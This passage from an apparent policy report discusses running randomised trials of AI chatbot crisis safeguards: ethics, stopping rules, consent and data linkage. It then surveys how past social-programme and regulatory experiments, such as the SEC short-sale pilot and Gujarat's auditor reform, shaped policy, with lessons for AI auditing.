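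Researchers can use the data to study risks to society and how well a company's measures reduce them, which would include a crisis safeguard. But Article 40 doesn't let researchers decide who gets the safeguard. They can ask for results from A/B tests the company has already run, which the detailed rules mention as an example. Otherwise they have to rely on quasi-experiments.

It is less clear whether Article 40 applies to chatbots. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and the Act has no category for chatbots. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, which doesn't describe a private conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September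 2025, far above the threshold. However, if only that feature counts as a search engine, Article 40 might not cover a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

Researchers have a stronger case for access to data on chatbots built into large platforms, such as Grok on X, because the platform has to assess the risks of its whole service. A companion app with five million users would be too small for Article 40 to cover, even if it were dangerous.

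### Withholding a safeguard

Better access to data doesn't settle whether a company may leave some users unprotected. In the earlier example, the holdback group had 20,000 flagged users, and the safeguard cut self-harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If the safeguard works that well, about 40 people in the group will harm themselves because they didn't get it. They are in crisis, they were assigned to the group at random, and the company could protect them at almost no cost.

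The main reply is that nobody knows in advance whether the safeguard works. Medical ethicists use the term equipoise for genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, and many consider it a condition for a fair trial. If the crisis message raised the risk of self-harm by 0.2 percentage points, showing it to a million flagged users would cause 2,000 extra cases. Without a comparison group, the company might never find out.

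This defence has limits. Experts agree that a chatbot shouldn't give suicidal users instructions for killing themselves, so no trial should remove the safeguard against that. Equipoise also becomes harder to claim the longer a holdback group lasts, because evidence accumulates.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by giving everyone a baseline measure and testing only an addition to it, as the Koko trial did. For example, everyone could get the helpline number while a random half also gets an offer to connect them to a counsellor. A regulator often needs to know only whether to require more than the baseline.

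If a company can hire only enough counsellors to cover another tenth of its users each month, a staggered rollout in random order is easy to defend, because a lottery is at least as fair as any other order. A company that could switch on a software safeguard for everyone tomorrow can't use this argument, because any delay would be its own choice.

Stopping rules limit the harm by ending a trial once the evidence is strong enough. To keep repeated checks from producing extra false positives, evaluators demand stronger evidence at the early ones. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule with five evenly spaced checks, the trial stops at check k if the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, exceeds

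z_k = 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

| Check | Share of data collected | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 percent. In a trial with 35,000 flagged users per group, the second check happens when each group has 14,000 users. If 140 people in the control group and 91 or fewer in the treatment group have harmed themselves by then, the trial stops for benefit and everyone gets the safeguard.

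Evaluators can require less evidence to stop the trial if the safeguard seems to cause harm, since continuing could hurt more people. An independent committee should see the results for each group and decide whether to stop. Company staff shouldn't see these results during the trial, because they might adjust the product in response or end the trial when the results suit the company.

Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate benefits, because a run of good results by chance makes stopping more likely. They also end the comparison before anyone knows whether the effect lasts. Evaluators should keep following both original groups, but once everyone has the safeguard, they can only compare early users with late ones.

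### Consent after Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread online. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, and those who saw fewer negative posts used more. The effects were tiny, around one word in a thousand.

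The paper said that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Few users could have known that the company might try to alter their mood, and the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board didn't review the study because Facebook had collected the data and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern that users hadn't had a proper chance to opt out.

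People may also object to experiments as such. In a series of surveys in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that many people disapproved of randomly comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. Companies constantly change their products without asking anyone, and a change without a control group can do just as much damage. This is a reason to supervise ordinary product changes more closely, but it doesn't justify secret experiments.

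Participants in the 2020 election experiments did give consent, which limited the studies to people willing to take part. Asking flagged users for consent would be harder, because someone in crisis is in a poor position to weigh up a consent form, and the request itself might affect what they do next. US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and would otherwise be impracticable, but they generally don't cover research that a company pays for and conducts itself.

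A company could tell all its users once a year that it tests safeguards by lottery, describe the kinds of change involved and offer a simple way to opt out. It should offer the opt-out before it assigns people to groups. For children, the company should ask parents when the account is opened. Asking only after the classifier flags a child could reveal to a parent something the child had told nobody else. An outside ethics board could review each trial.

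### Linking chats to hospital records

Finding out whether a safeguard prevents injuries requires linking chatbot accounts to health records. This shouldn't reveal to the chatbot company which users went to hospital, or to the hospital which patients confided in a chatbot. Even a bare list of flagged users is health information, because it names people whom software has classified as suicidal.

Evaluators can measure the effect on injuries without seeing the conversations. The company could send a trusted research centre a list of users with each person's identifying details, their assigned group and an encrypted marker for whether the classifier flagged them. The list could include many unflagged users, so that appearing on it reveals nothing about a person's state of mind. The centre would match the list to hospital records, delete the names and let researchers see only totals. It should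 also withhold very small totals, because one case among 14-year-old girls in a small town could identify a child.

Many chatbot accounts contain only an email address, so some matches will fail. If failures are equally common in both groups, the trial loses statistical power but the comparison stays fair. Asking users for permission to link their data shrinks the sample much further. If one in five flagged users agrees, a trial that needs 35,000 people per group has to ask 175,000 per group. Evaluators should ask before assignment where possible, because people who have seen the crisis message may be more or less willing to agree.

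Where the law allows it, linking data without individual consent will make the results more representative of users. But the company would then have to justify using people's most private data without asking them, and a leak could discourage people in crisis from confiding in anyone. Linking the full text of chats is therefore hard to defend unless users have agreed.

### Evidence that could end up in court

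A company that measures harm creates evidence that others can use against it. If a trial shows that a chatbot's old design led to 40 extra cases of self-harm, the families' lawyers will ask when the company found out and why it didn't act sooner. A holdback group adds to the risk, because a family could argue that the company had a working safeguard and deliberately withheld it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general cited 80 incidents when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to measure harm.

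US federal courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as proof that a company had been negligent. This rule encourages companies to fix their products, but it generally doesn't protect the study that revealed the problem. Lawmakers could extend some protection to registered trials, for example by preventing plaintiffs from using the mere existence of a control group as proof of negligence. Protecting the trials' results would go too far, since injured people may have no other way to show what happened.

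Failing to test a product also carries legal risks, because plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have tested it. A trial with outside ethical review, a baseline of protection for everyone and a stopping rule would be much easier to defend in court than an internal experiment that the company abandoned when the results looked bad.

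## Social programme trials and how officials used them

Officials may ignore a trial even if it is well designed and honestly reported. Governments have run large randomised trials of social programmes since the late 1960s, so the record of how officials used the results is much longer than it is for AI. People who argue that trials influence policy often cite four: US welfare-to-work programmes, Mexico's PROGRESA, a US study of job training, and Moving to Opportunity, which helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods. Policy changed after each of them, but it is often unclear how much the trial contributed to the change.

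### Welfare-to-work in eight states

In 1981 Congress gave US states more freedom to make people on welfare, mainly single mothers, look for work or do unpaid work for their benefits. The Reagan administration planned no evaluation. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* (Gueron, 2015) recounts how MDRC, a nonprofit research organisation, got $3.6 million from the Ford Foundation and spent two years seeking the cooperation of some 30 states. Gueron was then MDRC's research director and later became its president.

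Eight states agreed, and each tested its own programme in ordinary welfare offices with regular staff. Across the eight states, 28,500 people were randomly assigned either to meet the new requirements or to be excused from them. MDRC couldn't afford to survey so many people, so it relied on the states' existing records, usually for about two years. This limited what it could measure but meant that few people dropped out of the data.

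Most of the programmes raised employment and reduced welfare payments, but only modestly. State officials had to defend effects of 5 to 10 percentage points while governors elsewhere boasted of moving tens of thousands of people from welfare into jobs. The control groups showed that many of those people would have found jobs anyway.

Greenberg and Wiseman (1992), in *What Did the Work-Welfare Demonstrations Do?*, list 19 sets of cost-benefit estimates from MDRC's trials of welfare-to-work programmes. Taxpayers gained in 17 of them, but the people on welfare lost in nine, generally because their benefits fell by more than their earnings rose. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Evidence on the Impact of Work Requirements in Need-Tested Programs* likewise concludes that such programmes didn't raise incomes unless they also topped up earnings. These results gave legislators a stronger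 case for the programmes as a way to save money than as a way to reduce poverty.

The Family Support Act of 1988 extended work-related requirements nationwide. Ron Haskins, then a Republican congressional aide, called it "the best story I know of how research influenced policy". Gueron attributes this influence to the simplicity of random assignment, similar results in very different states, good timing and persistent communication. MDRC gave more than a hundred presentations in one year and avoided taking sides. The trial results also affected the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates for the legislation.

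But Greenberg and Wiseman note that much of the law went beyond what the trials had tested. It required parents of children as young as three to take part, which only five of the state programmes had done, and none of those five reported separate results for these parents. It also paid for extensive education, although only one of the programmes evaluated by 1987 had included this. In their view, MDRC persuaded Congress mainly that states could reform welfare through their existing agencies. MDRC was also lucky with its timing, because the results reached Congress before other researchers could criticise them.

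Gueron accepts that politics and values mattered more than the trials, and later events support this. In 1988 legislators took the modest gains as a reason to spend more on welfare-to-work programmes. By 1996 the welfare rolls had grown, and some people took the same gains as a reason for drastic change. Congress then abolished the entitlement to welfare.

### PROGRESA and a change of president

In 1997 Mexico began paying poor rural mothers on condition that their children went to school and the family had regular health checks. The programme, PROGRESA, included a trial from the start. *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study* (Behrman, 2007) describes a staggered rollout in 506 communities with over 24,000 households. Payments started in 320 communities in 1998 and in the other 186 in 2000. The government hired the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington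 to evaluate the programme.

Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, reports that secondary school enrolment in rural areas rose by 11 percent among girls and 7.5 percent among boys within two years. PROGRESA's first director, José Gómez de León, had wanted an outside evaluation partly to protect the programme from politicians. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term, and their anti-poverty programmes tended to end when they left office, even when the next president came from the same party.

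Vicente Fox took office in December 2000 as the first opposition president in more than 70 years. His minister of social development was sceptical of PROGRESA, and there were rumours that she would replace it. Instead, Fox's government renamed it Oportunidades and expanded it from 2.3 to 4.2 million households.

Lustig gives much of the credit to the evaluation and to the former academics who held senior posts in government. Lustig is not a neutral source, having helped to arrange the evaluation and written newspaper columns urging Fox's government to keep the programme. Behrman, who was a consultant to the evaluation, interviewed 39 people and concluded more cautiously that it helped the programme to last and grow but deserves only a small share of the credit for the programme's success. Fox also had an obvious political reason to keep paying 2.3 million families.

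Leão (2019), in *Experimenting on the Poor*, explains that Brazil evaluated its own cash transfer programme with simulations and qualitative studies instead of a randomised trial. That programme expanded similarly, so a trial can't have been essential to expansion. Leão argues that the need to make handing out cash look legitimate shaped both governments' choice of evaluation.

Critics also dispute the quality of the Mexican trial. *A critical analysis of a randomized controlled trial evaluation in Mexico* (Faulkner, 2014) finds significant omissions in the usual account of it. In a blog post, Faulkner argues that officials didn't choose the treatment communities at random, that the analysis ignored selective dropout, and that there was contamination. Behrman describes the assignment as random. Few politicians would have examined such details, so the trial's reputation probably mattered more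 to the programme's survival than its technical quality.

President López Obrador's government ended the programme in early 2019, despite good evidence that it worked. Americas Quarterly reports that about $3 billion of its budget went to a new scholarship scheme, and that the health and nutrition incentives disappeared. *Rolling Back Progresa* (2025) compares areas where many families had received the payments with areas where few had. School enrolment fell immediately, especially among boys of high school age, and the drop was larger than the original gain.

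### Job training and an 80 percent cut

By the mid-1980s, the US Department of Labor had spent about $50 million on non-randomised evaluations of its main job training programme. Two expert panels concluded in 1985 that most such studies weren't credible. The department then paid for a randomised trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act, which funded local agencies to train poor adults and young people.

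The researchers approached more than 200 local agencies, but only 16 agreed to take part. Between 1987 and 1989, the trial randomly assigned about 20,600 applicants either to be offered training or to be barred from the programme for 18 months. Over 30 months, training raised earnings by about 15 percent for the women who enrolled and 8 percent for the men. It had no detectable effect on the earnings of out-of-school people aged 16 to 21. In the first 18 months, the young men offered training earned less than those in the control group.

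Those early results came out in 1993. Two years later, Congress cut the budget for year-round youth training by about 80 percent, or roughly $500 million. If the trial caused the cut, few trials have had such a large and direct effect on spending.

The main rival explanation is that Republicans, who won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, were looking for programmes to cut and might have cut youth training anyway. But adult training, which had done better in the trial, lost far less money in the same round. This suggests the results influenced where the cuts fell, even if they didn't create the demand for cuts, though adult training may also have had stronger political support.

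The evidence may not have justified such a deep cut. The losses among young men were concentrated among those with an arrest record, and they appeared in survey answers but not in employers' wage records. The trial also tested only the training at 16 volunteer agencies. It showed that this training wasn't working for young people, which is a good reason to stop paying for it, but it couldn't show whether better training would have helped them. The gains for adults may not have lasted. When Congress's audit office followed up the participants after five years, the remaining gains were no longer statistically significant.

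### Moving to Opportunity's second verdict

From 1994 to 1998, the US housing department randomly assigned 4,604 families in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York to three groups. The first received a rent voucher that worked only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10 percent, plus help with finding a home. The second received an ordinary voucher, and the third received no voucher. About half of the families offered the restricted voucher used it.

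Congress cancelled money to expand the programme after protests in Baltimore's suburbs in 1994, before there were any results. The results disappointed those who had hoped that moving would help people earn more. Surveys after about five years, and again after 10 to 15 years, found that adults had better mental health but no higher earnings. Their children did no better on school tests.

In 2015, when many of the youngest children were in their twenties, the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz linked the original groups to tax records. Children who were under 13 when their families joined the trial and who moved with the restricted voucher earned about 31 percent more as young adults than similar children in the control group. Children who were older when they joined gained nothing and may have lost slightly.

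The researchers split the children by age long after the trial began, which is normally a reason for caution. However, Chetty and Hendren's separate study of millions of families that moved also found that children gained more the earlier they moved.

If evaluators had stopped after the 10-to-15-year survey, they would have missed the programme's main economic benefit. Test scores were a surrogate outcome for later success, and in this case they were misleading.

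The new results did reach policymakers. In 2016 the housing department required 24 metropolitan areas to base voucher values on neighbourhood rents, so that vouchers would be worth more in expensive neighbourhoods. In 2019 Congress funded a programme to help families with children move to better areas. But the department had been trying neighbourhood-based vouchers in Dallas since 2011, after settling a lawsuit over segregation. The tax records probably strengthened the case for a policy already under way.

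### What the four trials share

| Trial | Who delivered the programme | Main data | First assignment | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-to-work | State welfare offices | Administrative records | 1982 | 1988 |
| PROGRESA | National programme | Household surveys | 1998 | Expansion from 2001 |
| Job training | Local training agencies | Surveys and wage records | 1987 | 1995 |
| Moving to Opportunity | Housing authorities and nonprofits | Surveys, later tax records | 1994 | 2016–2019 |

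In all four, the organisations delivering the programme were much like those that would run it permanently. Erica Baum, who helped to draft the 1988 welfare law, stressed this. Earlier pilots run by experts had produced good results that vanished when ordinary agencies took over. An AI safeguard run by a company's best engineers during a trial could likewise perform worse when a smaller company operates it.

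Each state in the welfare trials was testing its own idea, so state officials already had an interest in the results. The job training study influenced policy without that advantage. Cost figures helped in both cases because legislators could compare the results with other uses of the money. Administrative data made Moving to Opportunity's second set of findings possible, since researchers could trace the children two decades later without surveying them.

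Political support can also disappear during a trial. *A "Politically Robust" Experimental Design for Public Policy Evaluation* (King, Gakidou and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial of Mexican health insurance designed to withstand this. The researchers matched similar areas in pairs and randomised within each pair. If a politician insists on treating a control area, the researchers can drop that pair and the remaining pairs stay balanced. The trial can then continue, but its results no longer cover the dropped areas.

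The four trials are famous because policy changed after them, so their shared features are not enough to show what makes a trial influential. For example, if 80 percent of both influential and ignored trials reported cost figures, there would be little evidence that reporting them increased a trial's influence.

Officials did very little with the findings of MDRC's first large trial, Supported Work, although experts widely accepted them. From 1975, the programme offered a year of structured, paid jobs to people who struggled to find work. Among women who had been on welfare for a long time, it raised employment about two years later from 40.6 to 49.1 percent, an effect as large as many in the later welfare trials. Gueron attributes the limited response to the programme's cost, the lack of state involvement in designing it, and Reagan's election in 1980. These explanations are plausible, but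 it is easy to find reasons once the outcome is known.

### Telling mayors about research

Researchers can avoid this selection problem by randomising who hears about the evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this with Brazilian mayors, who have considerable power over local policy (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021).

The heads of 1,818 municipal governments were due to attend a convention in late 2016. Researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which trials had found to be effective. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities were. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

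Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 percentage points. This intention-to-treat effect is a better estimate of what a campaign to inform officials would achieve than the effect of attending.

The session may have worked because it told mayors about the reminder letters or recommended them, rather than because it presented the research behind them. A third of control municipalities already used reminders, so the idea wasn't new to everyone. The session also didn't change the use of another common tax policy, so it didn't just make mayors keener to collect taxes. But no group heard the recommendation without the evidence, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

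In a separate experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a study about early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They were willing to give up more for larger studies, which also changed their beliefs more. They made no such distinction between studies from rich and developing countries. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their beliefs at all.

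The officials still paid too little attention to sample size. Suppose an official gives a study a weight of π and their earlier belief a weight of 1 − π. If the precision of a study depends only on its size n, then for two studies j and k, a perfectly consistent official (one who follows Bayes' rule) would choose weights so that

[π_j ÷ (1 − π_j)] ÷ [π_k ÷ (1 − π_k)] = n_j ÷ n_k

For example, if a small study gets a weight of 0.2, a study 10.9 times as large should get about 0.73. In the experiment, a study from Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one from Jamaica, but the ratio of their odds, w/(1 − w), where w is a study's weight, was only 1.8. At that ratio, if the smaller study got a weight of 0.2, the larger one would get only 0.31.

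This matters for AI because small trials are often published first. A minister who read only that the small *BMJ* study of Australia's age limit had found no detectable change could easily give that result too much weight. Evaluators should therefore tell officials plainly which effects a small study could have missed.

### What American cities did with 73 trials

Officials can know a trial's result and still not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up every eligible trial that 30 US cities had run, mostly between 2015 and 2019, with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that advises governments. The cities had tested changes to letters, emails and other messages, for example to get people to pay overdue bills. Conditions for using the results were excellent, because city staff had helped to design the messages, legal and political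 objections had been dealt with before the trial, and the changes cost little.

Even so, cities adopted the tested treatment after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 percent). The strength of the evidence had surprisingly little effect on whether they adopted it.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
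| Changed a message the city already sent | 67% |
| Introduced a new message | 12% |

The best predictor by far of whether a city adopted a message after the trial was whether it had already been sending a version of it beforehand. If it had, someone was already responsible for sending the message and only had to change the wording. If the message was new, someone had to find the staff and money to keep sending it, which usually didn't happen. Forecasters, most of them researchers, had expected adoption rates for existing and new messages to differ by 11 percentage points, but they differed by 55.

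The cities didn't choose at random which trials used existing messages, so something else could explain part of the gap. For example, they may have tried new messages for ideas they were less sure about. But DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar gap among trials within the same city, and it persisted after they accounted for other features of the trials. Forgetfulness doesn't seem to explain it either, because 14 of the 15 staff who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly. When asked what would help most, city employees chose priority from their leaders, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

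Because of this inertia, the cities improved the targeted outcomes by only 0.89 percentage points on average. The researchers estimate that using every effective treatment would have improved them by 2.7 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues also collected figures from other settings, and these vary widely. Of 41 projects that received innovation grants from the US aid agency, 24 percent later reached more than a million people. China's government extended 54 percent of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. However, Chinese officials often chose favourable places for the experiments and made an extra effort there, so a high adoption rate doesn't show that they followed good evidence.

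### Good news, bad news and inertia

The Brazilian experiment and the American study addressed different questions, so their findings need not conflict. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about good evidence with mayors who may not have, and found that hearing about it changed policy. In the American cities, staff had all received the results of their own trials, and stronger results made little difference to adoption.

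Inertia also seems to matter in both countries. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the information had a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message. Most municipalities whose mayors attended the session still weren't using reminders one to two years later.

The American study is also too small to rule out a real role for evidence. Cities adopted 17 percent of the treatments with the smallest effects and 38 percent of those with the largest. With about 24 trials in each group, this 21-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 25 points, so the influence of evidence could be anywhere from nothing to very large.

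Officials may also respond differently to good and bad news. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with about 400 people, many of them policymakers, at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. They reported in 2023 that participants changed their beliefs more when a programme did better than they had expected than when it did worse. Participants also gave too little attention to confidence intervals.

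This could make officials too optimistic even if they see balanced evidence. Suppose officials expect a safeguard to cut self-harm by 10 percent. Half of them read a trial that found a 20 percent cut and raise their estimate halfway towards it, to 15 percent. The other half read a trial that found no effect and lower theirs only 30 percent of the way to zero, to 7 percent. Their average estimate rises to 11 percent, although the two trials' results average 10 percent.

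Hjort and colleagues looked for the same pattern among Brazilian officials and didn't find it. Their estimate for large studies was imprecise, and the two experiments involved different programmes and kinds of people, so both results could be right. Officials' decisions also depend on more than their beliefs. Congress acted quickly on bad news about youth training because many of its members already wanted to cut spending.

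### From tax letters to AI rules

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. Few people would lobby against them, but a rule that makes AI companies hire outside auditors or delay a release has well-funded opponents who can commission their own studies and dispute unfavourable ones. A mayor alone can approve a letter, while a new AI law may need a legislature, a regulator and the courts to agree. The 10-point effect therefore probably overstates how much evidence alone would help a contested rule get adopted.

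The welfare and job training histories are closer to AI regulation because people fought over both programmes. The trials didn't settle what the government should aim for in either case, but their results were more useful for narrower questions, such as how much a proposal would cost or which part of a budget to cut. Similarly, a trial of crisis safeguards is more likely to change how a regulator words an existing duty than to persuade a hostile legislature to create one.

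The finding about existing messages is more likely to carry over to AI regulation, since regulators and companies have routines too. If a trial showed that connecting suicidal users directly to a counsellor works better than referring them to a crisis service, California could amend its existing referral duty, which companies already have the staff and software to meet. Outside audits would need new institutions, and good trial results might go unused for years if nobody had the job of creating those institutions.

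Evaluators should still test measures that need new institutions, as well as small changes to existing safeguards, because measures of the first kind may prevent the most harm. Before such a trial, they should settle who would run and pay for the measure afterwards. For example, a regulator could set aside a budget for auditors and name the official who must recommend keeping, changing or dropping the measure within three months of the results.

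## Experiments on regulation itself

The welfare and job training trials tested services that governments offered to people. Safety rules constrain firms, which can sue to stop an experiment and often hire the people who check whether they comply. A few regulators have tested rules on firms anyway, and their experience is a better guide to what an AI regulator could do.

### Lifting a stock market rule for every third company

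Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. After share prices fell sharply in 1937, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked at trading in 20 stocks over two short periods and found a lot of short selling. In 1938 it adopted the "tick test", which broadly let traders sell short only at a rising price. In 1976 the SEC proposed suspending the test temporarily, but the New York Stock Exchange and others objected, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 1980.

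The SEC finally ran a trial under Regulation SHO, a set of short-selling rules adopted in 2004. Its *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO Pilot* (2007) describes how staff sorted the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, by stock exchange and then by trading volume, and picked every third one. From May 2005, traders could sell these stocks short without passing the tick test or Nasdaq's similar test. Although the selection wasn't random, it is hard to see how a company's exact place in the list could bias the result. The method also gave both groups a similar mix of heavily and lightly traded stocks. The analysis covered 943 pilot stocks and 1,890 control stocks, and the two groups had looked much alike before the pilot.

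On the exchanges that used the tick test, short sales rose from 24.4 to 26.3 percent of trading volume in the pilot stocks over the first six months. In the control stocks they fell from 24.3 to 24.2 percent. The difference-in-differences estimate is an increase of 2 percentage points, so the test had been limiting short sales. But the number of shares that traders had sold short and not yet bought back didn't change detectably.

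The staff also looked for signs that short sellers were pushing prices down artificially. If they were, pilot stocks should have had more sudden falls that quickly reversed. Such falls did become more common over five-minute periods, but so did sudden rises that reversed, which suggests slightly more volatile prices rather than manipulation. The increase in volatility was mostly in smaller companies' stocks.

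The SEC had said in advance that it might abolish the tests, extend them or keep them, so the results were directly relevant to a decision it had to make. At least four outside teams studied the pilot at the same time. According to an SEC (2006) speech, nine of the 12 outside experts at a meeting on the results supported removing the tests, and the other three gave no direct opinion. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006) proposed removing them in December 2006, and the SEC abolished them in July 2007, 69 years after introducing the first of them.

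### The crash after the repeal

Share prices collapsed the following year, and some critics blamed the repeal. They relied on a before-and-after comparison, and the failure of several large banks is a more obvious explanation. But the pilot couldn't rule out their claim. The SEC staff had analysed six months of 2005 in which share prices generally rose, which is weak evidence of what short sellers do in a panic. The staff had also warned that traders might behave differently once the change was permanent, and that manipulators might have held back while the SEC was watching.

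In September 2008 the SEC temporarily banned short selling in financial companies' shares. *Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective* (2023) explains that researchers struggle to learn from such bans because regulators impose them in response to events that also affect prices. By December 2008, Congress was asking about the old short-sale price tests. *Analysis of a short sale price test using intraday quote and trade data* (Aromi and Caglio, 2008) examined for the SEC's chairman how restrictive a new version would be.

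In early 2010 the SEC brought back a limited version of the uptick rule, Rule 201, also known as the "alternative uptick rule" (National Law Review). It applies only after a stock has fallen at least 10 percent in a day, and lasts until the end of the next day. This was a reasonable compromise if the pilot settled the question for normal markets but not for crashes. But the SEC had little direct evidence that the new rule would help in a crash.

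If the SEC had kept the tick test for a random tenth of stocks in 2007, it could have checked whether those stocks fell less than the others in the 2008 crash. Traders would have had to keep following two sets of rules, but they had already done so for two years. An AI regulator that relaxes a duty after a trial in calm conditions could likewise keep it for a small random group of systems, so that it can measure the duty's effect if conditions change.

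Two further problems limit what we can learn from the pilot. One is interference between stocks, which Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020) use the pilot to study. Short sellers with limited money could have moved it from control stocks to pilot stocks, which would exaggerate the effect of lifting the rule for all stocks. Short selling of control stocks barely changed, which suggests that this shift was small, unless another trend was raising short selling at the same time.

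The other problem is that academics have reused the pilot in dozens of papers on unrelated outcomes, such as how companies invest or report their profits. Davidson Heath and colleagues showed in 2023 that many of these findings may be false positives, because each paper tested its own outcome without accounting for the tests in other papers. A regulator that publishes data from an experiment should ask researchers to register what they plan to test.

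### Factories that hired their own auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Until 2015 each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, and randomly assigned about half to a package of four changes for 2009 and 2010:

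- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees (about $900), it was nearly twice what control factories said they paid.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these rechecks more closely earned more.

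The researchers also rechecked some control factories to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. Auditors hired by the factories they inspected reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
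|---|---|---|
| Factory hired the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned at random | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factory falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the factories researchers assigned them to. This is good evidence that the auditors' incentives caused most of the problem, rather than a lack of skill or a few dishonest firms.

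Pollution also fell under the new system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups, including those that hadn't filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few very dirty control factories. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

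The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Honest audits mattered most to those factories because they had the most to lose. According to its own records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

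The trial can't show which of the four changes caused its results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every factory in the treatment group. The effect of each change probably also depends on the others. For example, without rechecks, auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent numbers.

### What Gujarat's regulator changed

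According to 3ie, which funded the trial, the regulator approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and cited the trial in a revised scheme issued in January 2015. Auditors are now randomly assigned and receive a set fee, and academic experts recheck their work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software makes the assignments, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can influence them. Neither account mentions the accuracy bonus, so the statewide scheme may be weaker than the package in the trial. Neither reports whether pollution fell across the state.

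The regulator may not have needed a trial, because everyone involved already thought the old system was failing. The companies had gone to court to have the audits abolished. Pande (2016), one of the trial's researchers, writes that they called the programme useless because the regulator never did anything with the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them. This order put pressure on the regulator to reform the system whatever the trial found.

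But a regulator who only suspects that auditors lie doesn't know how often they do, whether a new system would stop them, or whether factories would then pollute less. 3ie claims only that the trial contributed to the reform, and credits the court, public anger about pollution and the regulator's involvement from the start as well. The regulator has since run another experiment with some of the same researchers. J-PAL reports that in that experiment, factories randomly chosen for a market in pollution permits cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent.

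### From factories to AI developers

AI developers also choose most of their outside assessors, and some developers pay them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator should instead assign the assessors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. The regulator could also hire a second team to repeat some of the work. Rechecks needn't be frequent to deter cheating. If each report has an independent 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an assessor who files ten false reports has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked.

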